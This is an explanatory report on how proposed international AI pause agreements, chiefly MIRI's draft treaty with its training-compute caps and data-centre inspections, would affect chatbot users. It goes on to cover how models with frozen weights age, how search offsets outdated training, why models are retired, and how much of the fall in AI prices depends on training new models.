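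The first two figures are calculated from the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, on the assumption that each hour did as much work as an hour of pretraining. Judging by these figures, a company could still adjust how a chatbot behaves but could not do much to extend its abilities. DeepSeek probably could not have turned V3 into R1 under this rule, since the estimates for the two models differ by several times 10^23 operations. For Grok 4, the allowance is about a five-thousandth of the compute used in its original training.

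The limit applies to each run, and Scher and colleagues give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A company might therefore try ten runs of 9 × 10^22. But both inspectors would have to approve each one.

That veto does not appear in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier version has the same limits but gives the decision to an international agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer can go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. A 15-member council supervises the agency and decides most matters by majority. In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree. A Chinese official could therefore block a large update to ChatGPT,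 and an American official could do the same to DeepSeek.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict research, because a better training method can improve a model as much as a larger training run. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The restrictions would cover work on stronger general-purpose training methods and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Such work also makes chatbots cheaper. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list.

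The draft encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and officials could allow even very large training runs for purposes they considered safe. Changes that don't alter a model's weights, such as rewriting a chatbot's instructions, don't count as training, so OpenAI could keep improving the ChatGPT app even though it could barely change the underlying model.

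### How inspectors would tell answers from training

A large data centre that runs chatbots could switch to training and quickly break the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. They want continuous on-site monitoring because monthly inspections would be useless.

The most promising method is for inspectors to replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones. The chips could still serve a chatbot but could hardly train a large model, because thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than when they answer separate users. This assumes the training methods of 2025, and MIRI was still investigating such limits in a project it published in July 2026.

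Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or have the operator declare what the chips were doing and then rerun some of the work to check. Rerunning a chatbot's answers would normally require the users' questions. Scher and colleagues say the methods must keep sensitive user data away from inspectors, but they leave the design for later.

Some of the permitted controls could make a chatbot slower. The coalition's technical body, which would run the inspections, could limit how many operations a chip performs per second or how fast it reads its memory. Both speeds affect how quickly a model produces text and how many people it can serve at once. The draft doesn't guarantee a minimum level of service.

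If the technical body decided it could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is the most direct threat to an existing chatbot, because it could lose the computers it runs on even if nobody found fault with the model. Scher and colleagues think current technology would require either permanent on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better tools exist. They expect secure controls inside the chips to take another two to five years to develop.

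Inspectors would probably go to the biggest data centres first, which would protect most users. Each council member could veto a shutdown, so the United States could keep an American data centre running over China's objections. But China would then have reason to suspect secret training there, which the inspections are meant to prevent.

### Moving the chips

Unlike Yudkowsky's 2023 demand, the agreement his institute proposed would keep the large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries more time to react if one government broke the agreement. They decided the benefit was not clearly worth losing everything the chips can do.

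The agreement would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost around $500,000. The limit is measured in H100-equivalents, so an owner could not avoid it by buying fewer, faster chips.

Most users of large chatbots should keep their service during this process. Under the timetable in an appendix, officials would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. These clusters could usually stay where they were and continue serving users. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, from 16 to 100, could take two years to find and register.

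The main text is stricter than the appendix. Article V gives each country 120 days to move all covered clusters, however small, into declared facilities. According to the commentary, the work could take longer because the facilities might need more space. Under a strict reading of Article V, a company might have to give up its server room before there was room for its chips elsewhere.

Chip owners would have to give 14 days' notice of each move and wait for approval. The chips could not serve users while in transit. A large provider could route requests to another data centre, but a company with only one cluster would have to rent computing power or go without.

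Chatbot providers could run short of computing capacity later. The council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. If demand for chatbots grew faster than the supply of chips, providers would have to ration access, even though nobody had restricted the models.

### What different users would notice

People who use hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would probably notice nothing on the first day, because these run in large data centres, which the timetable leaves in place. Answers might become slower over the following months if inspectors limited the chips. Companies could still make small corrections to their models, but they couldn't train much larger successors.

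This assumes that the user lives in a country that has joined. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members, though people there could still use chatbots hosted in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off that access as a possible further step. A country that left the agreement would have to surrender or disable all its covered clusters during a 12-month notice period, so chatbots could no longer run on them.

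**A firm running an open model on its own cluster** would face more disruption. If it ran DeepSeek-R1 for its staff on 64 H100s, for example, it would have to declare the chips and move them into a monitored facility. It would still own them and could use them over a network, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing. But a hospital or law firm may have bought its own machines specifically to keep confidential documents in the building.

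The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to evade the limit, so the firm could not avoid the rule by spreading the chips over four offices. But a smaller installation might be enough. R1's 670 gigabytes of weights slightly exceed the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s, so the model needs two such servers, or 16 chips. The rule covers only clusters of more than 16 chips, so a firm could run the whole of R1 on its own premises without inspection, though not for very many people at a time.

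Someone with a home computer could carry on as before. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit corresponds to about 50 to 160 PCs. People could also keep models they had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and say it isn't feasible to stop people from using them because developers have released the weights of many of them.

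A hobbyist could also fine-tune such a model. A single H100 would need about 117 days to reach the level that requires approval, and a typical home computer would need roughly one to three years. The technical body could lower the limit on clusters, and the commentary gives eight H100s as a possible limit. That would still exempt home computers, but it would cover the firm with two servers.

### Who decides that a model is safe?

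The promise covers "safe" applications, but Scher and colleagues provide no procedure for certifying an existing model as safe. In practice this helps users, because a model needs no certificate to stay in service. The technical body may test models that developers train or retrain under the new rules, but it does not review chatbots that have stayed unchanged since the agreement began.

MIRI says in its explanation of the limits that people may continue to use older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The articles themselves don't state this. They protect old models only by not banning them, so that protection could disappear if the coalition later added rules on inference.

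The authors think governments would have to control a model's use as well as its training if it could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI researchers. They admit that this would require more invasive checks. It is much easier to detect that a data centre is training a new model than that an old one is helping someone design its successor.

In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have such abilities. Three months later, MIRI still believed that frontier models weren't dangerous in the relevant sense, but wrote that they might be close. GPT-6 Astra has since been rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Governments that took up the draft in late 2026 would have to make the judgement again for much stronger models. They might keep last year's chatbots in general use and restrict the newest, though the draft treats them alike.

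The United States and China would make that decision. Any amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it, and other members have no vote, so people in Germany or India could lose a chatbot through a change their own government opposed. On the other hand, the rules could not become stricter unless the two rivals agreed, except that in an emergency the head of the technical body could alone tighten the limits on training, cluster size and research for 30 days.

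Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The AI agreement is less strict, since it would prevent anyone from building another model above the limit but would not require anyone to delete an existing one.

### Designs that limit running as well as training

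Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting inference as well as training in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training an AI and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's and about twice the estimate for Grok 4, so companies could build new flagship models for a while before they reached it.

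The limit on running a model equals the computing power of about 100,000 H100s at full speed. One copy of a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs a server or two, which is thousands of times less. A popular service runs many copies at once, and might reach the limit if regulators counted them all as a single system. That would be odd, because Aguirre wants to stop any one AI from becoming superhuman, and separate copies answering separate people don't form a superhuman AI.

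A limit on inference is worth considering because reasoning models do better when they spend more computation on a question, so an old model can become more capable without any training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their agreement. It also means a company could improve an existing chatbot for its users by giving it more time to think, as long as the company had the chips. A strict limit on inference could prevent that improvement.

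*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, goes further. It proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and letting companies deploy an AI system only with a valid safety justification. Developers would have to give grounds for believing that the system will not do certain dangerous things. They can't read a model's behaviour from its weights, so even the maker of a fairly harmless chatbot might struggle to do this. Unless the law exempted models already in use, this plan could remove a chatbot that MIRI's would leave running.

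In a 2023 paper, Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap. It would ban the development of AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computation, which governments could later change. Because the ban covers development, a lower cap would restrict new models, while a chatbot trained legally under the old cap could stay in service. It would be at risk only if governments also applied the new cap to models already in use.

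*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends strict oversight rather than a ban for models that cross a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Companies could still develop a more powerful successor to today's chatbots if it passed these audits.

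### Would a cap this low freeze consumer AI?

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as MIRI's cap allows, and xAI has sold it since 2025 without a catastrophe. Critics can reasonably ask why ordinary users should give up better chatbots for such a low cap. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table", and Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial abilities among the drawbacks of their plan.

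Their main answer is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence. Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will improve a model's ability to guess the next word, but they can't reliably predict what the model will be able to do. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Grok 4's record shows that one model of that size was survivable, but it is much weaker evidence of what somebody could build with the same computation and better methods.

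The institute also expects training methods to improve during the one to two years it imagines would pass before any agreement takes effect. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP after two years would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 at the start, about twice what R1 required. MIRI published an analysis in December 2025 suggesting that the gain might be as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap after one year would match one that had taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, more than the estimate for the largest first-generation Gemini.

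This makes the cap look less severe for consumers, because new small models could be quite good. But it also weakens the cap as a safety measure, so the technical body might lower the cap. Most of the gain would have to come before the agreement started, because the research rules are meant to stop such progress afterwards.

MIRI aims to stop superintelligence, not all progress beyond today's models. It hopes there is a wide gap between today's models and superintelligence, but because it can't tell how wide, it recommends keeping new models below the current frontier as a precaution. Consumer AI would therefore stop advancing in the way people are used to, which MIRI defends as necessary for safety. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. For much of that time, the best general chatbot on the market might be one whose main training had finished before the agreement was signed.

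## Would a chatbot stay usable if its model could not be updated?

A chatbot with frozen weights would stay usable for years, though it would get worse at some tasks. Web search can make up for much of what the model doesn't know about recent events, but correcting its behaviour, teaching it new skills and repairing some safety faults all require more training. Most such repairs would fit under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, but a complete ban on fine-tuning would rule them all out.

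### What ages in a fixed model

A model's weights don't wear out, so a model that can translate a letter or explain photosynthesis today will do it equally well in ten years on any computer that can still run it. But its knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from. A model frozen in 2026 will keep giving 2026 tax rates and phone prices. The code it writes may call functions that programmers have since removed from the software or found to be unsafe.

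A model that can't be updated also becomes easier to misuse over time. A model learns to refuse harmful requests partly from examples of attacks that developers already know about. People keep inventing new ways to phrase such requests and sharing the ones that work, and a frozen model can't be trained on these.

Without updates, a model's knowledge soon goes out of date. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) covers 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company finances and drug labels. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, and the models tested offline got between 3.5 and 21.5 per cent right. Some of those correct answers were guesses.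 When asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models picked the CIA because of its long history of covert operations.

### How far search makes up for old training

Search raised Luna's accuracy to 93.5 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 21.5 to 74 per cent, or to 90 per cent with OpenAI's own search service.

The GPT-4.1 result is the most relevant to a frozen chatbot. The model's training data ended in mid-2024, so it was well over a year out of date, and it got only 14 per cent right offline. Its age hardly mattered when it had the same search tool as GPT-5.2, a model released eight months later. It then scored 72.5 per cent, almost the same as the newer model.

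Skill at searching mattered much more. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored only 27 per cent, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, wrote its search commands in the wrong format in 44 per cent of cases. A company that couldn't retrain such a model would have to compensate with better software, which can make a big difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 per cent with the search program that Zhang and colleagues wrote and 40 per cent with Anthropic's own search service.

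Even with search, models still get many hard questions wrong. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on questions from three existing collections, including one that experts had revised until leading models failed. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4 to 49.3. When the two best systems failed, they had usually found the information they needed, but a conflicting page misled them. For example, an old page may give last year's record holder, while a newer one gives the record for a single country. Everyday questions are easier than these, so the scores understate how useful search is to most people.

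Models also often answer without opening the pages their searches find. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. Luna opened no page in about half the cases where it searched. In a controlled version of the test, answers across all the models were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3 per cent when it cited a page it had opened.

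Some of these mistakes come from the model's old training. When the researchers put the right page into the prompt, Google's gemma-4-31b stopped endorsing outdated claims about footballers, which it had done in 14 of 50 cases. But the small model qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49. Inside qwen3-8b, the researchers found that the player's new club often ranked above the old one in the later stages of processing, but fell below it just before the answer. A company can reduce such errors without retraining the model. In one task, repeating the question after each page the model opened fixed about a quarter of the failures.

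None of these studies tested a model five or ten years past its training cutoff. By then, many more web pages would contradict what the model learned, and it might not know enough about a new technology or war to search for it effectively. For the first year or two, though, search seems to work well enough that most users of a good chatbot would rarely notice that its training data is old.

### What a company can change without training

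Companies already adjust chatbots a great deal through written instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a set that requires the chatbot to browse whenever a question could benefit from current information and includes the warning "your knowledge is very likely out of date". As a model aged, its developer could make these instructions stricter and add a short list of major recent events.

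A business can also connect its own documents to a chatbot. A shop's assistant can read today's price list, and a programmer's assistant can read the manual for the latest version of a library, even if neither existed when the model was trained. This makes each answer somewhat slower and more expensive, because the model has to process the material every time.

New tools can add abilities that the weights lack. For example, a model can write a program to do a calculation it would get wrong on its own. A company can also put a small, separate filter in front of the model to catch new kinds of attack, and a rule on large models would not cover training that filter.

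Instructions don't always work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and its partners turned Qwen3.5-397B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, into an assistant for lawyers and other professionals. They gave several models a full set of search tools for research tasks. Every model sometimes wrote a report without searching, and a typical report of this kind cited seven made-up web addresses. The team corrected the habit by training on pairs of responses, one that searched and one that didn't, to make searching more likely.

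### What needs more training

A model's tendency to flatter people or invent sources is in its weights. A filter can block a request for a weapon recipe, but it can't easily reduce these tendencies, because they show up in ordinary conversations. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then went back to the previous version. A company can go back only if it has an earlier version without the fault.

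Filters also don't protect downloaded models, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out. The developer would have to build the fix into the weights of a new version.

Chen and colleagues found that a quick repair to a model can make it less safe. Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5 per cent on their test of political neutrality. A short round of training raised this to 85.3, but lowered the model's score in adversarial safety tests from 95.9 to 78.8. The finished Thomson model, after much more training, scored 97.3 on neutrality and 93.4 on safety. A rule that allowed only one repair might have left users with the first retrained version, which was easier to attack.

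New skills can come from the same kind of training. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this. But Epoch AI concludes that o1 gained far more from a small amount of reasoning training than GPT-4o would have from the same amount of extra pretraining. Supporters of a strict pause therefore have a reason to restrict updates. If SemiAnalysis is right, a mid-2024 pause on pretraining alone would not have stopped o1, o3 or the GPT-5 series.

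### How much computation an update takes

Developers have published a few figures for updates, and they cover a wide range.

| Update | Training compute (FLOP) | Under a cap of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| All post-training of EngGPT2, a small model | 3.6 × 10^20 | Allowed |
| Political retraining of Qwen3.5-397B | 5.1 × 10^20 | Allowed |
| One round of preference training for Thomson | 2 to 3 × 10^21 | Allowed |
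| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 to 2.9 × 10^22 | Allowed, perhaps with approval |
| Thomson's second stage of reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Thomson's continued pretraining on new text | 2.5 × 10^23 | Prohibited on this estimate |

The first figure comes from *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers spent 0.6 per cent of their total computation on post-training. The R1 figure is a calculation from the hours in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 80 hours, and Epoch AI rates each chip at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of that speed:

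512 × 80 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 0.7 to 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, took 198 hours to train on the same chips, or 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Each run is below the cap of 10^23 FLOP. These chip-hours are a better guide to the compute used than the rounded totals for V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could probably have turned V3 into R1 with that cap on each run.

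The Thomson figures may be too high. For continued pretraining, Chen and colleagues assumed that their chips ran at 85 per cent of full speed, but Epoch AI usually assumes 15 to 35 per cent. At 35 per cent the run would come to 1.03 × 10^23, almost exactly the cap, and at 15 per cent it would be well below. An inspector and a developer could easily disagree about whether such an update was legal.

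A smaller model would not have this problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 chip-hours of continued pretraining, mostly on 974 billion tokens of text. That is 2 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP under Epoch AI's assumptions. The final reinforcement learning run took only 763 hours.

### The same updates under three rules

The Future of Life Institute explained the 2023 letter as restricting only large new training runs. A rule like that would allow every update in the table. The largest update used a fortieth of 10^25 FLOP.

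The 10^23 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft agreement would let developers repair a model, but updating its knowledge of the world would be harder. By the rule of thumb for training compute, DeepSeek-V3 could learn from about 450 billion new tokens under the cap, or 3 per cent of its original training text. That is still many times the length of English Wikipedia, so it should be enough to cover the main events of a few years. A model with ten times as many active parameters could learn from only a tenth as many tokens, so the cap would restrict flagship models most.

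A complete ban on fine-tuning, like the one in the Sanders–Casar pause for large models, would prohibit all six updates. The political retraining of Qwen3.5-397B took 210 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,100 at the hourly price implied by the Thomson run. If a company found that its chatbot encouraged suicidal users, and a similar amount of training could fix this, the ban would forbid the fix unless it exempted safety updates. The company could still add filters and instructions, or withdraw the model.

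Such an exemption would be hard to define by compute alone. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning to reason step by step with less than 10^20 FLOP, according to The Decoder. That is a fifth of what the political retraining took, although Phi-4 is a far smaller model. A compute allowance large enough for safety fixes would therefore also permit some upgrades. A better exemption would let the developer retrain for a stated safety purpose and require an outside evaluator to compare the model's dangerous abilities before and after. The evaluation would make this slower than an ordinary fix, so the developer would also need permission to make urgent repairs first and have them tested later.

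### How long companies keep a model anyway

Users don't get to keep a model for very long even without a pause. These are the dates for some well-known ones in ChatGPT:

| Model | Released | Retirement date in ChatGPT | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 27 June 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 |
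| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI's notice before retiring a model from ChatGPT varies. The Decoder (2026) reports that users of o3 got 90 days and users of GPT-4.5 only 30, while Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) puts the notice for GPT-5 at three months. Business customers may get a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers who pay for direct access often keep a model longer, as they did with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

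GPT-4o is the best-known case because OpenAI removed it twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that the company took it out of ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some users had become attached to its warm and often flattering style. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of the final retirement. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

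The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand, since only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent was still several hundred thousand people. Users started petitions, and some called the model a best friend (Quartz, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate it themselves. They could only imitate it, because OpenAI has never released the weights.

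This turnover has become routine. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers in April 2026. In May, it made a lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default and gave paying users of GPT-5.3 three more months with that model. It then changed GPT-5.5 Instant to give more readable answers and removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code. Retiring GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 would give it a six-month lifespan, the same as GPT-5.

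Anthropic also retires models, but it has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which would allow it to bring one back. Subscribers can't use a preserved model unless the company decides to run it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, unusually, kept it available in its Claude app.

### Would a pause keep favourite models in service?

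Companies give two main reasons for retiring models, and a pause would weaken both. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". With no new releases, it would have less need to free capacity. OpenAI pointed out that most users had moved to GPT-5.2, which they couldn't have done if a pause had prevented that model. A company's best model would almost certainly stay in service during a pause, since withdrawing it would leave customers with something worse.

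Older and less popular models would be more likely to be withdrawn. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Each model needs chips kept ready to run it, even when few people use it. A company that had five models when a pause began could still save money by dropping three. If an international agreement also limited the supply of chips, as MIRI proposes, the company would have even more reason to use them all for its popular models.

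Whether a chatbot stays usable also depends on what the pause forbids. If companies could still improve small models, a newer one might become cheaper than an old flagship and nearly as good, and users would gradually leave the flagship, as they did GPT-4o. If the pause barred all fine-tuning, a company that found a serious fault it couldn't contain with filters might have to withdraw the model instead of repairing it.

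A pause on new models from mid-2024 would probably have helped people who liked GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had no GPT-5 to replace it with in August 2025, and GPT-4o might still be ChatGPT's main model. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after its release, and those updates shaped the personality that people later missed. If fine-tuning had been barred too, users would have kept the May 2024 version instead. A pause also doesn't require a company to keep serving any model. To be sure of keeping a particular model, users would need a contract that guarantees access or their own copy of the weights.

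## Which price cuts, features and usage limits depend on new models?

Most price cuts come with new models, so a pause on training would slow them. How much it slowed them would depend on the compute threshold, because some of the models that brought the largest cuts were small. A company can add features such as memory or a search tool to an old model, but assistants that carry out long tasks on a computer have so far needed further training. Usage limits depend mainly on how many chips a company has, so a halt on building data centres could tighten them even if it didn't restrict any models.

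### Why the same answer gets cheaper

Developers who build on a company's model usually pay per million tokens. The price of an existing model can fall when the model becomes cheaper to run. This can happen because newer chips do more work per dollar, or because better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chip, for instance by answering many users at once.

A company can also train a small new model to match an older large one by using more text, better text, or answers written by the large model (a method called distillation). The small model needs fewer operations for each token, so it costs less to run. Competition affects how much of the saving reaches the buyer. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that competition among companies hosting downloadable models had reduced profit margins and so lowered prices.

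Companies rarely cut the price of a closed model they already sell. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent in June 2025 and said it was serving exactly the same model with better software. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one such price change in data from April 2024 to November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost a third as much per token as Opus 4.1, but customers had to switch models to get the lower price.

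The price of GPT-4's level of ability shows the same pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score on the MMLU exam. In March 2023 the cheapest was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo lowered the price to $15 in November 2023, GPT-4o to $7.50 in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 18 cents in February 2025. The price fell 200-fold in under two years, but a developer who stayed with the original GPT-4 would have missed these cuts.

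Downloadable models are a partial exception, because any host can offer them and undercut the others. In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price for the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 20 cents to 13 cents between December 2023 and April 2024, though the model hadn't changed.

### How fast prices fall

Researchers agree that prices have fallen but disagree widely about how fast. Epoch AI's study of six tests found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent at the time of the study, so it was unclear whether they would last.

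Price per token can mislead because reasoning models use far more tokens per answer. A model that charges half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much per answer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. On a software engineering test, they had so few models that the data were consistent with no fall.

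Within these averages, prices fell much faster for hard work than for easy work. They fell 31-fold a year in the group of models with the best science scores, but only 1.7-fold a year in the weakest group. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has probably gained much less from falling prices than someone who uses it for research.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He collected 21,024 list prices and estimated that the price of a token at a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. Models already on sale became only about 7 per cent cheaper each year, so nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

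The decline also came in steps. Half of it occurred in two months of 2025: February, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered Zhu's data, and September, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. His index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's figures describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's cover the whole range of models on sale. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37 to 57 per cent a year. Prices may have dropped faster in the first two years after ChatGPT. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 600-fold fall in prices since 2020, but its estimates for cheap and mid-priced models imply yearly declines of 47 and 36 per cent, close to Zhu's.

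Test scores are another weak point, because a new model will look more capable and better value than it is if its training data included the test questions. When Zhu dropped six tests that showed signs of this, his estimate fell from 40 to 29 per cent.

Most users care about the price of a completed task, but the evidence on how it has changed conflicts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling 13-fold a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that it had fallen at all. He says his result can't test Epoch AI's estimate, because his data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind it and he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026.

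### A task that costs a dollar

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the decline. They assumed that downloadable models sell at close to cost, so that any faster fall among all models reflects competition squeezing profits. Then they divided out the falling price of hardware and called the remainder algorithmic progress. For the science questions, the yearly factors are roughly

3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

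"Algorithms" covers serving software, better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, and most of these reach users through a newly trained model. The hardware factor may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that costs fall 30 per cent a year, but their source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean a fall of only 23 per cent.

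Suppose a task costs $1 today. After two years its price would be $1 divided by the yearly factor squared:

| Assumption | Yearly decline | Price after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median, per token | 50-fold | 0.04 cents |
| Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, per task | 13-fold | 0.6 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 5.3-fold | 3.5 cents |
| Zhu, models of equal ability, per token | 40 per cent | 36 cents |
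| Hardware alone | 23 to 30 per cent | 49 to 59 cents |
| Zhu, models already on sale | 7 per cent | 87 cents |

The per-token rows assume that the task takes the same number of tokens throughout.

A user limited to hardware gains would pay around 50 cents for something that might otherwise have cost 3.5 cents, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Zhu's figures give a much smaller difference, roughly 50 cents against 36 cents. As the last row shows, companies may keep the hardware savings. They would also be under less pressure to share them with no new models entering the market.

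Cheaper computation has given ordinary subscribers better models and looser usage limits at the same price. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI launched it in February 2023 and still did in late 2025.

New models can also raise costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that bills are rising because models are doing longer tasks, and that the leading models still do these tasks for about 3 per cent of what a person would charge. Under a pause, users would avoid the cost of a more expensive flagship model but could not use it for longer tasks.

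### Which price cuts would survive?

A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would preserve most of the price decline. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with far less compute than that, accounts for about a third of the price fall that Zhu measured in February 2025. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 nano is the smallest and cheapest GPT-5 model, so a company could probably train something similar under the ban.

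Small models do more cheaply what large models could already do, often by learning from the large models' answers. If nobody could train a larger model, companies could keep lowering the cost of today's best quality, but they would have no better model to copy.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have a greater effect, ruling out another DeepSeek-V3 or R1, but some very cheap models would still be legal. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and 9.8 trillion training tokens, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the rule of thumb. In Epoch AI's data, it beat GPT-4's score on the science questions in December 2024 at a price of 12 cents per million tokens. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and a company could still train a new model on an existing flagship's output.

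Simple work would probably keep getting cheaper under the lower threshold. The best answers, whose prices have fallen fastest, would benefit less. Small models may also gain less from new training methods than the historical record suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes one analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale, and the rest came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

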